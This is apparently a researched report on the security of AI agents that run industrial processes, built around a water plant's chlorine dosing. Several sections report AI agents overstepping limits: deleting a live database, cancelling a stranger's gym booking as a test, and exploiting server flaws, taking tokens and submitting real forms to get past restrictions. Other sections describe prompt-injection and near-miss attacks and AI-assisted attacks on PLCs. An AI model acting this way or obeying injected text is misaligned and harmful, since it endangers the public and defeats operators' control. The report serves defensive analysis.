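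In a team of two robots, the system normally made one model call that contained both robots' observations and returned an action for each. When the researchers placed the contamination notice only in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs. When only the second robot saw the notice, the first never carried out harmful actions. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the text, arguing that the model chose the first robot's action before it reached the notice. That cannot be right for a single call, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes any answer. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the model tended to assign the harmful actions to the second robot, whichever robot had seen the notice.

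They then gave each robot its own model call. In this round, the second robot had joined the attack in three of five runs under the shared call, but it joined in none with separate calls. The attack's overall success fell only from 90% to 50%, because the first robot still obeyed the notice in its own observations. The average share of food items put away also fell, from 80% to 60%.

The robots still shared a memory, and a more elaborate notice spread through it. The notice presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food, and led the second robot to break it in one run of five. In four of the five runs, the second robot repeated the false story in its written reasoning, though in most of those runs it still acted correctly.

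These percentages are rough because each attack condition had only five runs. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, the system had no filters, and the researchers put the text directly into the observations instead of having a camera read it. The experiment is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it succeeds. When the model chose a harmful action, the simulator almost always carried it out. In 13 of the 30 team runs with an attack in the main comparison, the robots completed both the harmful actions and their proper job, so a supervisor who checked only the job would have missed the attack.

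### Commands that are harmful only today

Office agents face the same kind of injection, but many attacks on them aim at actions that are always wrong, such as sending a password to a stranger, and a security rule can forbid those. At the water plant, a dose of 2.1 mg/L is right in dry weather and 2.6 mg/L is right during a storm. An attacker only has to get the agent to set either dose in the wrong weather. Since both commands are sometimes correct, nobody can recognise the attack from the command alone.

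Models are much worse at resisting this kind of request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary test injections, which typically demand something unrelated to the user's task, with injections that ask for a slightly wrong version of it. In one banking example, the unrelated injection asked the agent to change the user's password, while the other asked it to schedule the right payment a day late. For four of the seven models tested, the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are collections of simulated office, shopping and similar tasks for agents.

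| Model | AgentDojo, ordinary injection | AgentDojo, near miss | AgentDyn, ordinary injection | AgentDyn, near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 6.3% | 31.6% |

The comparison is not quite even. A near miss counted as a success once the agent made the wrong tool call, while an ordinary injection had to pass the test collection's check of the resulting state. The software that wrote the near misses also had the correct action in advance. An attacker would often have to guess it, though a waterworks' usual dose is fairly easy to find out. However, Gong and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any model, whereas a determined attacker would. The uneven scoring seems unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap, so low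 success rates on ordinary injections are weak evidence of how safely an agent would set a dose.

An attacker may not need an instruction. A false report of a storm gives the agent a reason to raise the dose, and defences that scan data for instructions would miss the report because it contains none.

### How often attacks succeed now

Published success rates vary widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests in August 2026. Attacks using instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found an average of 19.6% across several models, some of them old. Only 8.4% of those attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but it completed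 just 52.6% of its proper tasks while under attack, down from 75.0%. An attacker who fails to change the chlorine dose might therefore still stop the agent from setting it correctly.

Scoring mistakes can badly distort such figures. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, whatever values it entered. The program reported a success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%. Another fault kept 91% of the attack texts from reaching the agent, but each one still counted as a trial, which would make almost any defence look good.

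The water plant's agent may read the same ticket every hour, so the chance that any attempt succeeds matters more than the rate for one. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeded independently at OpenAI's rate of 3.77%, an agent that read the attacker's text every hour would have a 60% chance of being hijacked within a day. The true chance is likely to be lower, because a model that has ignored a text once will probably ignore it again. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 that newer ones have since replaced. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success had reached 78.6%, or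 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without safeguards would have passed 99% before the 30th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

Filtering removes suspicious text before the model receives it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that check emails and files and withhold those containing malicious instructions. Wang and colleagues found that defences working on text alone are efficient but not robust against sophisticated attacks. An attacker can keep rewriting the text until the filter passes it. SecurityWeek reports that attacks adapted in this way did better against the defences of Gemini 2.0, an older model, in 16 of 24 cases. Of the 41 defences Wang and colleagues reviewed, only six could pick out a suspicious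 passage within a longer message. Google gives no figure for how much useful text its filters remove. That loss could matter at the water plant, because a genuine ticket telling staff to disregard an analyser resembles an injection.

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in data. *CoER* (2026) trained a model against attacks that grew stronger as its defences improved. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, successful attacks fell from 42 to 15 out of 144. Without an attack, however, the trained model completed only 11 of 16 tasks, compared with 15 before training. Under attack it completed slightly more than the original model, so most of the loss in performance occurs when there is no attack, which at most plants is nearly all the time. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that similar training of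 Gemini reduced successful attacks without making routine work less efficient, though Google again gives no numbers. Training may also fail to carry over to new kinds of attack. Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist injection, failed against 3.2% of ordinary injections and 36.7% of near misses in Gong and colleagues' tests on documents.

A more thorough approach separates trusted from untrusted text. One part of the system plans the work from the user's request alone, and another reads the outside documents but cannot change the plan. At the water plant, the part that reads tickets might pass on only whether an analyser is out of service and until when. An injected order to raise the dose would then not reach the planner, although a false report about the analyser still would. This makes the system less flexible, because the planner cannot respond to a warning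 that its designers did not foresee. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined security, usefulness and speed. Some of those that control the agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

The remaining option is to let the agent read anything but restrict its tools, especially after it has read untrusted text. Nassi and colleagues recommended blocking an assistant from launching other agents once it has used outside data, and Gavish says Google's current defences include rules on which tools may follow one another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a security policy. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, 58% of attacks succeeded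 without Progent and 10.8% with it. An attack rewritten to get around Progent did no better, and succeeded 2.6% of the time across all the applications. By contrast, in earlier work the paper cites, adapted attacks beat defences inside the model's own context more than 90% of the time.

With Progent, the share of Slack tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, and the runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. On office tasks, the share fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though no attack had succeeded there without Progent. The researchers wrote their adapted attack by hand, so a stronger one may exist.

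Such restrictions are awkward for an agent that reads tickets every hour. If the water plant withdraws the agent's authority to set the dose whenever the agent has read a ticket, the agent can never set the dose alone and must send its proposals to an operator. If the policy instead permits any dose between 1.5 and 3.0 mg/L, it permits both 2.1 and 2.6 mg/L whatever the weather. The policy can reliably enforce that range, but an attacker can still choose the wrong dose within it.

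## How intruders take over the controllers themselves

Text hidden in a ticket can only make the water plant's agent do what it already has permission to do. An intruder who can reach the PLC doesn't need the agent. If the intruder sets the dose to 2.6 mg/L, the pump speeds up as it would after a change by the agent or an operator. But the agent will probably overwrite that dose at its next hourly run, so getting one command accepted is easier than controlling the water for long.

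### Why a valid command is enough

Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems at US water and wastewater utilities in July 2026, according to CISA figures reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Their most common way in was a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. Utilities use these modems to reach distant towers and pumping stations, but anyone who scans the internet may find one that has a public address. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 addresses, but only one machine tried to write data, Help Net Security reports.

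Some exposed controllers still use the manufacturer's default password, which attackers can look up. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos called such targets "very low-hanging fruit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Many older industrial protocols have no password check, so a better password does not secure them. A command in such a protocol contains a location in the PLC's memory and a value to write there, but no proof of who sent it, and the PLC carries out any correctly formed command. Speakers at a summit held by the SANS Institute, a security training company, said that many industrial security problems involve no sophisticated exploit, because the systems are behaving as designed.

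Even when a PLC requires a login, an intruder may be able to use a connection that is already open. SCADA software usually stays connected to the PLCs because operators need constant readings. Someone who takes over the SCADA server can send commands through those connections, and the PLCs cannot distinguish these commands from an operator's.

The July attacks had limited physical effects. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported that at least seven states had reported incidents in a single week, and that an alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described flooding and lost water pressure. Some utilities issued boil-water notices or switched to manual control, but officials reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. In Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed a malfunctioning well, restored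 a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents kept their water because the town's tower usually holds two days' supply.

US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the attacks in Minnesota. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, nobody has publicly attributed to AI any of the water attacks or a separate attack that shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The attackers would hardly have needed AI against controllers with default passwords.

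### What an AI layer adds

An AI that sets a dose must be able to read live data from the plant and change the dose, so the computer it runs on must have credentials for both. The PLC's own control rule needs no credentials because it runs inside the PLC.

At the water plant, an intruder could reach the agent's computer through the link it uses to fetch tickets, then change doses using the agent's account. Defences against prompt injection would not stop this, because the intruder gives the model no text to read. The plant's log would show an ordinary dose change by the agent. If a supplier maintains the AI remotely, an intruder could also get in through the supplier's account.

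### Attackers who used AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan much of the intrusion and to write and refine the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data.

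The attacker, who had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems, asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude identified a server linking that network to the plant's systems as an important target. A single password protected the server's login page. Claude generated lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. The attack had no physical effect, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

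Dragos concluded that the AI had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours but added no new way of attacking industrial equipment. The second finding is fairly credible because Dragos sells protection against such attacks and could gain from exaggerating them. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. An AI that uses both office and plant data needs a link like the server Claude picked out.

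By August 2026, attackers were using AI against PLCs directly. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that unnamed attackers were finding exposed Siemens controllers in the United States and accessing them with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The targeted models included safety controllers. The attackers read and wrote data, which the agencies interpret as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The agencies report no physical effect. They say AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise such scripts require, but give no measurements.

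An openly destructive attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 involved both information-technology systems and industrial devices, according to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack as a recent example of the danger to industrial systems, but does not mention AI use or any effect on the power supply.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

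On 6 October 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of what AI models can do when attacking an industrial control network. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real PLCs, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Firewalls divided the network into zones, as in a working plant. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), Booz Allen used two leading models, which it did not name, and gave them the network's boundaries and general directions but no technical documents.

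The models achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it within minutes. Like the attackers in the July water attacks, the models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols.

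In the SCADA test, a model found a single gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified, and could have sent commands to all of them from there. It also tried to take over the control-room display. Its first change had no effect because it was made to a version of the screen that nobody was using, but a later attempt succeeded. The model's output described how an attacker could send harmful commands while making the screens show false readings, as Stuxnet successfully did. However, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the test did not show an operator being deceived in this way.

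Firewalls, separate network zones and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another method or route.

Booz Allen's staff approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so the models did not work entirely alone. The experiment's rules required this approval, but a real attacker could skip it. A more serious limitation is that Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, chose both the objectives and the environment. Eight objectives are also too few to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere, and Booz Allen calls the results preliminary.

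The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models against a harder target, a simulated research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The target was an office network, not a plant, but many intruders have to cross an office network to reach a plant, and that step may soon become much cheaper.

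### How often access leads to physical effects

A command that a controller accepts may still do no harm, because the control logic may overwrite the value or the process may not respond enough. In an experiment published in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how often AI agents got past these obstacles. They connected four commercial PLCs to simulations of four processes involving tanks and heaters. The simulation sent sensor values to a real PLC, whose outputs changed the simulated process.

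Each agent started with network access to one PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overheating the process. The agent could see limited process readings, but had to find out which protocol the PLC used and which values in its memory mattered. Each agent had 100 actions and one hour. Five models made three attempts at each combination of PLC and process, 240 runs in total.

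| Furthest point counted | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote data to the PLC | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the process in the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents achieved sustained physical impact in 31.3% of runs. In most of the failed runs, the agent either never read any data (98 runs) or changed a relevant value but could not hold the process in the harmful condition (62 runs). Hardly any runs failed between reading and writing, though Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers writable.

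Success rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and achieved the harmful goal in 38 of them, compared with 37 of 97 such runs for the other models combined. For GPT 5.5, communicating with an unfamiliar PLC was harder than manipulating the process the PLC controlled.

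Unfamiliar protocols stopped many agents. Only 12 of 60 runs obtained data from the Beckhoff controller, and only 12 from the Mitsubishi one. All 60 obtained data from the Siemens S7-300, one of the models attackers were targeting in August. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common protocol, every run got as far as changing a relevant value. Unusual equipment gives a plant some time, but it may barely delay an attacker with a better AI model.

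The automatic protections in the experiment left room for harm below their thresholds. In one process, the agents had to keep a tank more than 85% full, but the protection against overfilling acted only at 90%. They succeeded in 25 of the 34 runs in which they had changed a relevant value. In the hardest process, which had four connected tanks, they had to overfill one tank while keeping another between 45% and 60%. They succeeded in only 11 of 33 such runs.

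More detailed process readings also helped the attackers, raising their success rate after a relevant write from 44.2% to 64.0% in a comparison on two of the PLCs. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write. This separation is difficult with an AI controller, which needs both. An intruder who took over the water plant's agent would get both the dose control and the readings that show how the water responds.

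The experiment had no operators who could intervene, and 30 seconds in a harmful condition does not necessarily damage anything. On the other hand, GPT 5.5 is older than the OpenAI models that took over AISI's network, so the best current models would probably have a higher overall success rate.

### Whether engineering knowledge still protects plants

So far, nobody has publicly linked AI to an attack that had physical effects. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part in the physically disruptive attacks, because a utility can see the commands that reach its PLCs but not how the attacker prepared them. Investigators learned about Claude's role in Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's files.

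Serious physical attacks are rare, and a common explanation is that few attackers understand industrial processes. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) attributed the difficulty to industrial systems' unusual structures and proprietary protocols, and expected that machine learning could change it. Help Net Security puts more weight on knowledge of the machinery. It argues that sending a command is easy, but that an attacker who destroyed an Israeli food producer's refrigeration compressors had to know which valve positions would ruin them.

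The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water and desalination plants, which was supposed to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure. A mistake in its code made it delete itself before doing anything, and its support for industrial protocols was unfinished. The developers knew what they wanted to do to the water but failed at the programming, which AI now does well, so the case is poor evidence that they lacked engineering knowledge.

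AI does not yet remove the need for expertise in every attack. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one WAGO controller to another in about eight and a half hours, for $536. But they had to steer the model away from false leads and supply technical details. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that another company, Frenos, found that three leading models produced workable plans for attacks on infrastructure in about 90% of attempts. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* gives a much lower rate of complete success for the same three models, between 17.9% and 31.9%.

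PLCBench is the strongest evidence that AI is removing the limit, but it tested only part of the knowledge an attack requires. The researchers told the agents which condition would be harmful, and the agents had to work out how to produce it. Choosing that condition may be the harder part at a refinery or a refrigeration plant. At the water plant it is easy, because far too much chlorine is an obvious danger, but the intruder would still have to keep the dose high for hours while an agent resets it, an analyser measures the result and staff may test the water by hand.

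## How agents come to take actions nobody authorised

An agent can change a chlorine dose without authorisation even when nobody has broken into its computer. It may have access it should never have had, use legitimate access on behalf of the wrong person, or pursue its task in ways its user never agreed to.

Convenience is often the reason an agent has more access than it needs. Suppose an engineer at the water plant gives the agent an administrator's password because setting up a limited account would take a day. The agent can then change alarm thresholds as well as the dose, and one mistaken tool call would be enough to do so.

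A confused deputy is a trusted program that is induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The agent became one when a contractor's maintenance ticket got it to raise the dose, as Gemini did when it acted on the calendar invitations. This can also happen without hostile intent, as when an agent makes a change that a colleague requested in good faith but only an operator may order.

An agent can also go wrong when it has appropriate access and is working for an authorised user. If the water plant's agent were told to keep the chlorine reading at 1.5 mg/L, and its tools allowed it, the agent could recalibrate the analyser to show that value without changing the chlorine level in the water. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose.

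A confused deputy always acts on a request from someone else, but excess access and specification gaming can lead to unauthorised actions without one. A plant therefore has to guard against these two problems even if nobody attacks it and its staff never ask for anything improper.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The main official advice on these failures is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It appeared in May 2026, five months after the guidance on AI in OT, and mainly concerns language-model agents in ordinary IT systems. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

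The agencies call for strict least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. They treat identity as equally important. Agents use secret keys or tokens to identify themselves to other programs, and anyone who steals one can act as the agent. Monitoring software may then raise no alarm, because the commands come from a trusted identity.

An agent's actions are hard to trace, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for them. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, and when several agents share a job, each may log only its own part.

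The agencies illustrate the confused deputy with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

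Least privilege would have reduced the loss in this example, since the agent probably had no need to alter contracts. But a procurement agent has to be able to approve payments, so restricting its access would not have stopped the false payments. The payment system would also have needed to check on whose behalf the agent was acting.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks rules out using an agent to set a chlorine dose. The agencies use hypothetical scenarios to show how things can go wrong, but give no failure rates.

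### Checking each request

A proper check needs four facts about every request: who is asking, which action they want, on what object, and in what state the equipment is. The agent's effective rights *R* should then be the intersection of three sets:

*R* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is the set of things the user may do, *A* is the set of things the agent may do and *T* is the set of things the task needs. Each member combines an action, an object and a state, such as setting the main pump's dose while the analyser is in service. The agent may act only if the combination is in all three sets.

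Suppose a laboratory technician at the water plant finds that storm water is using up 1.1 mg/L of chlorine and asks the agent to raise the dose from 2.1 to 2.6 mg/L.

| Action | Technician may do it | Agent may do it | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the analyser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send a proposed dose to the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Set the dose | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
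| Recalibrate the analyser | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read last year's laboratory records | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The software rejects the dose of 2.6 mg/L even though it is correct. Because of this check, the water leaves the plant with 1.0 mg/L of chlorine instead of 1.5 until an operator responds. If the operator then gives the same order, all three sets contain it and the dose goes up. The state can still block an operator's order. For example, a plant might withhold the right to raise the dose while the analyser is out for calibration, so the same order could pass at nine o'clock and fail at ten.

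Existing security systems usually hold some information about *U* and *A* but none about *T*. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who works on two projects on a shared supercomputer and asks an agent to find out why a job in one of them failed. Hostile text in the job's log leads the agent to read the other project's files. The researcher has permission to read both projects' files, so the computer records only permitted activity. To detect the breach, the system would need a record of what the researcher had asked for.

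Li acknowledges that users may struggle to define an exploratory task in advance. Hourly dosing is much easier to define because it needs the same few actions every time. Li's paper is an argument and a research plan, and does not measure how many attacks such limits would stop.

The rule also controls who can give the agent orders better than it controls who can influence it. If the technician writes the storm-water result in the laboratory notes instead, the agent reads it on its next hourly run, which it carries out on the operators' behalf. The software then allows the agent to change the dose, because the operators and the agent are both allowed to set it and the task requires the change. This is what should happen when the note is true, but the software would also allow the change if the note were false.

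Li therefore recommends that text entering the agent's context keep a label showing its source and how far to trust it. Software outside the model could then require an operator to confirm any dose change that followed a contractor's ticket. But the software could establish only that the ticket was in the context, not that it caused the change.

### How ordinary shortcuts break the rule

A shared account removes *U* from the check. If every request reaches the SCADA software under the agent's own account, the software cannot tell the technician's order from the operator's, so it allows anything the agent is permitted to do. If the operators and the agent share one account, the software also cannot apply separate limits to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent or key that is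 missing from a trusted register.

The agent runs hourly and needs permission to set the dose for perhaps five minutes each time. A key that lasts a year also works during the other 55 minutes, for the agent or for anyone who has copied it. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when the job ends, so a thief would have only minutes to use a stolen one. This helps less if the thief controls the agent's computer and can wait for the next key.

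Software that checks permissions only at start-up will miss any later change in the user, the task or the state of the equipment. Suppose the agent starts on Monday with permission to raise the dose, and a technician removes the analyser on Tuesday. Software that relies on Monday's check will still let the agent raise the dose. The agencies describe a similar failure in a hypothetical customer-support system, where an attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses old permissions to reach account-management functions.

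The proposed remedy is a central service that checks identity and permission at every request. An hourly dose change can easily wait a second for this check. If the plant's PLC is one of the many that cannot verify a sender, the plant would have to put the check in a gateway in front of the PLC and close every other path to it. If the checking service broke down, the agent could not change the dose, and the PLC would keep delivering the last one even if the weather changed.

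### Agents with more access than anyone intended

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to solve the problem itself using a token for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS had meant the token for a limited purpose, but it carried broad permissions.

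Railway's system deleted a storage volume on a single command, without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent surviving restore point was months old. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, founder Jer Crane described how rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and how some could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

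The agent later generated text saying that it had acted on unverified assumptions. This attracted much of the attention, but a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted. The token's permissions matter more, because the same mistake would have produced an error message if the token had been properly limited.

A similar case followed in July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test version and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov attributes the damage to the unrestricted rights the developer had given the agent.

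An agent can also gain access it should not have because someone has misconfigured a network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The tests called for hacking, and the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one of the four incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. That is encouraging, but a correctly configured network would have made the model's judgement unnecessary.

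Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. A later search of 481 million found no others of similar severity. These figures do not give a useful failure rate, because most of the models in the larger set may never have been able to reach an outside system.

### Agents that worked around a limit

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. The user, identified only as Andrew, had asked OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks, to book his classes. The agent found that it could book him far beyond the gym's normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent replied that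 it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, which had worked and moved Andrew up to third. It could not put that person back.

The agent had the access of an ordinary customer. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the gym's website showed booking limits that the underlying system did not enforce. The system also let customers cancel bookings without checking whether the bookings were their own. The harm was small, but the agent had treated an irreversible action as a test.

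The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had used this sort of thing as a hypothetical example in his talks. The case also raises a question of responsibility. IBTimes UK notes that the relevant Australian computer offences require a person to have known that the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked a question.

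Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a broader set of cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Mint's report detail what access the models had and how they got past each obstacle.

| Access and task | Obstacle or limit | What the model did |
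|---|---|---|
| A university's public analysis tool, for a set of calculations | The tool returned an error | Exploited a software flaw to run commands on the university's server |
| A practice copy of a government form | The copy failed to load, or the model closed it | Submitted the real form |
| A web form to fill in | An instruction to stop before the final submission | Submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page |
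| A local government's property map, for locating a photograph | Restricted ability to click through pages | Took access tokens from the site's settings and queried the server directly |
| A tool for fetching web pages | A length limit that helps block injection attacks | Used link-shortening services |

Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, as Claude worked around restrictions when it could not otherwise finish a task. The repeated form submission looks more like an ordinary mistake. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

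Anthropic calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but it is judging its own product, and outsiders can check little of this because it has withheld most of the organisations' names. The Philadelphia police, however, published their own account. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre, but they objected to the delay.

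Training may have encouraged some of the workarounds. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. The company has also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and built tools that detect and block workarounds. In a test, the tools blocked every reported case, but this is little evidence that they would block workarounds nobody has found yet.

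### What carries over to a plant

None of these agents controlled industrial equipment. Most had a web browser, a command line or broad access to a cloud service, which gave them many ways around an obstacle. A dosing agent that can only read a few records and set one value has far fewer, unless an engineer gives it a command line for convenience.

The gym's missing check has a close industrial equivalent. A SCADA screen may reject a dose above 3.0 mg/L, but that limit does not prevent a higher dose if the PLC accepts any value from any program that can reach it. An agent looking for another way to finish its task could write to the PLC directly without meaning any harm.

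Confusion between live and test systems could also occur in a plant, since engineers try out an agent on a simulator before connecting it to real pumps. If the same credentials work on both, one wrong address sends a test dose into the public supply, whereas separate credentials make the command fail. If an operator asks whether the pump can deliver 3.0 mg/L, the agent might find out by setting the pump to that dose, as OpenClaw did with the cancellation.

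The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The water plant could withdraw the agent's permission to set the dose if the agent tried to reach the pump by another route after a refusal. This might stop a workaround before it succeeded, but a harmless retry during a storm could trigger the same rule and leave the operators to adjust the dose by hand.

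## How an approval gate works and which actions need one

At an approval gate, an operator at the water plant might notice that a proposed dose makes no sense for the weather, or that the ticket behind it came from a contractor who finished work last month. The gate protects the plant only if it holds the right actions for review and the equipment then does exactly what the operator approved.

### From proposal to execution

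Suppose the agent reads a laboratory note about storm water and proposes raising the dose from 2.1 to 2.6 mg/L. Its tool call first reaches the gate, a program that sits between the agent and the PLC and that the agent cannot alter.

The gate has to refuse the action, allow it or hold it for a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a fixed order for the gate's rules. Deny rules come first and block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. The gate therefore blocks an action that matches both a deny rule and an allow rule, and it holds an action that nobody foresaw for a person instead of sending it straight to the pump.

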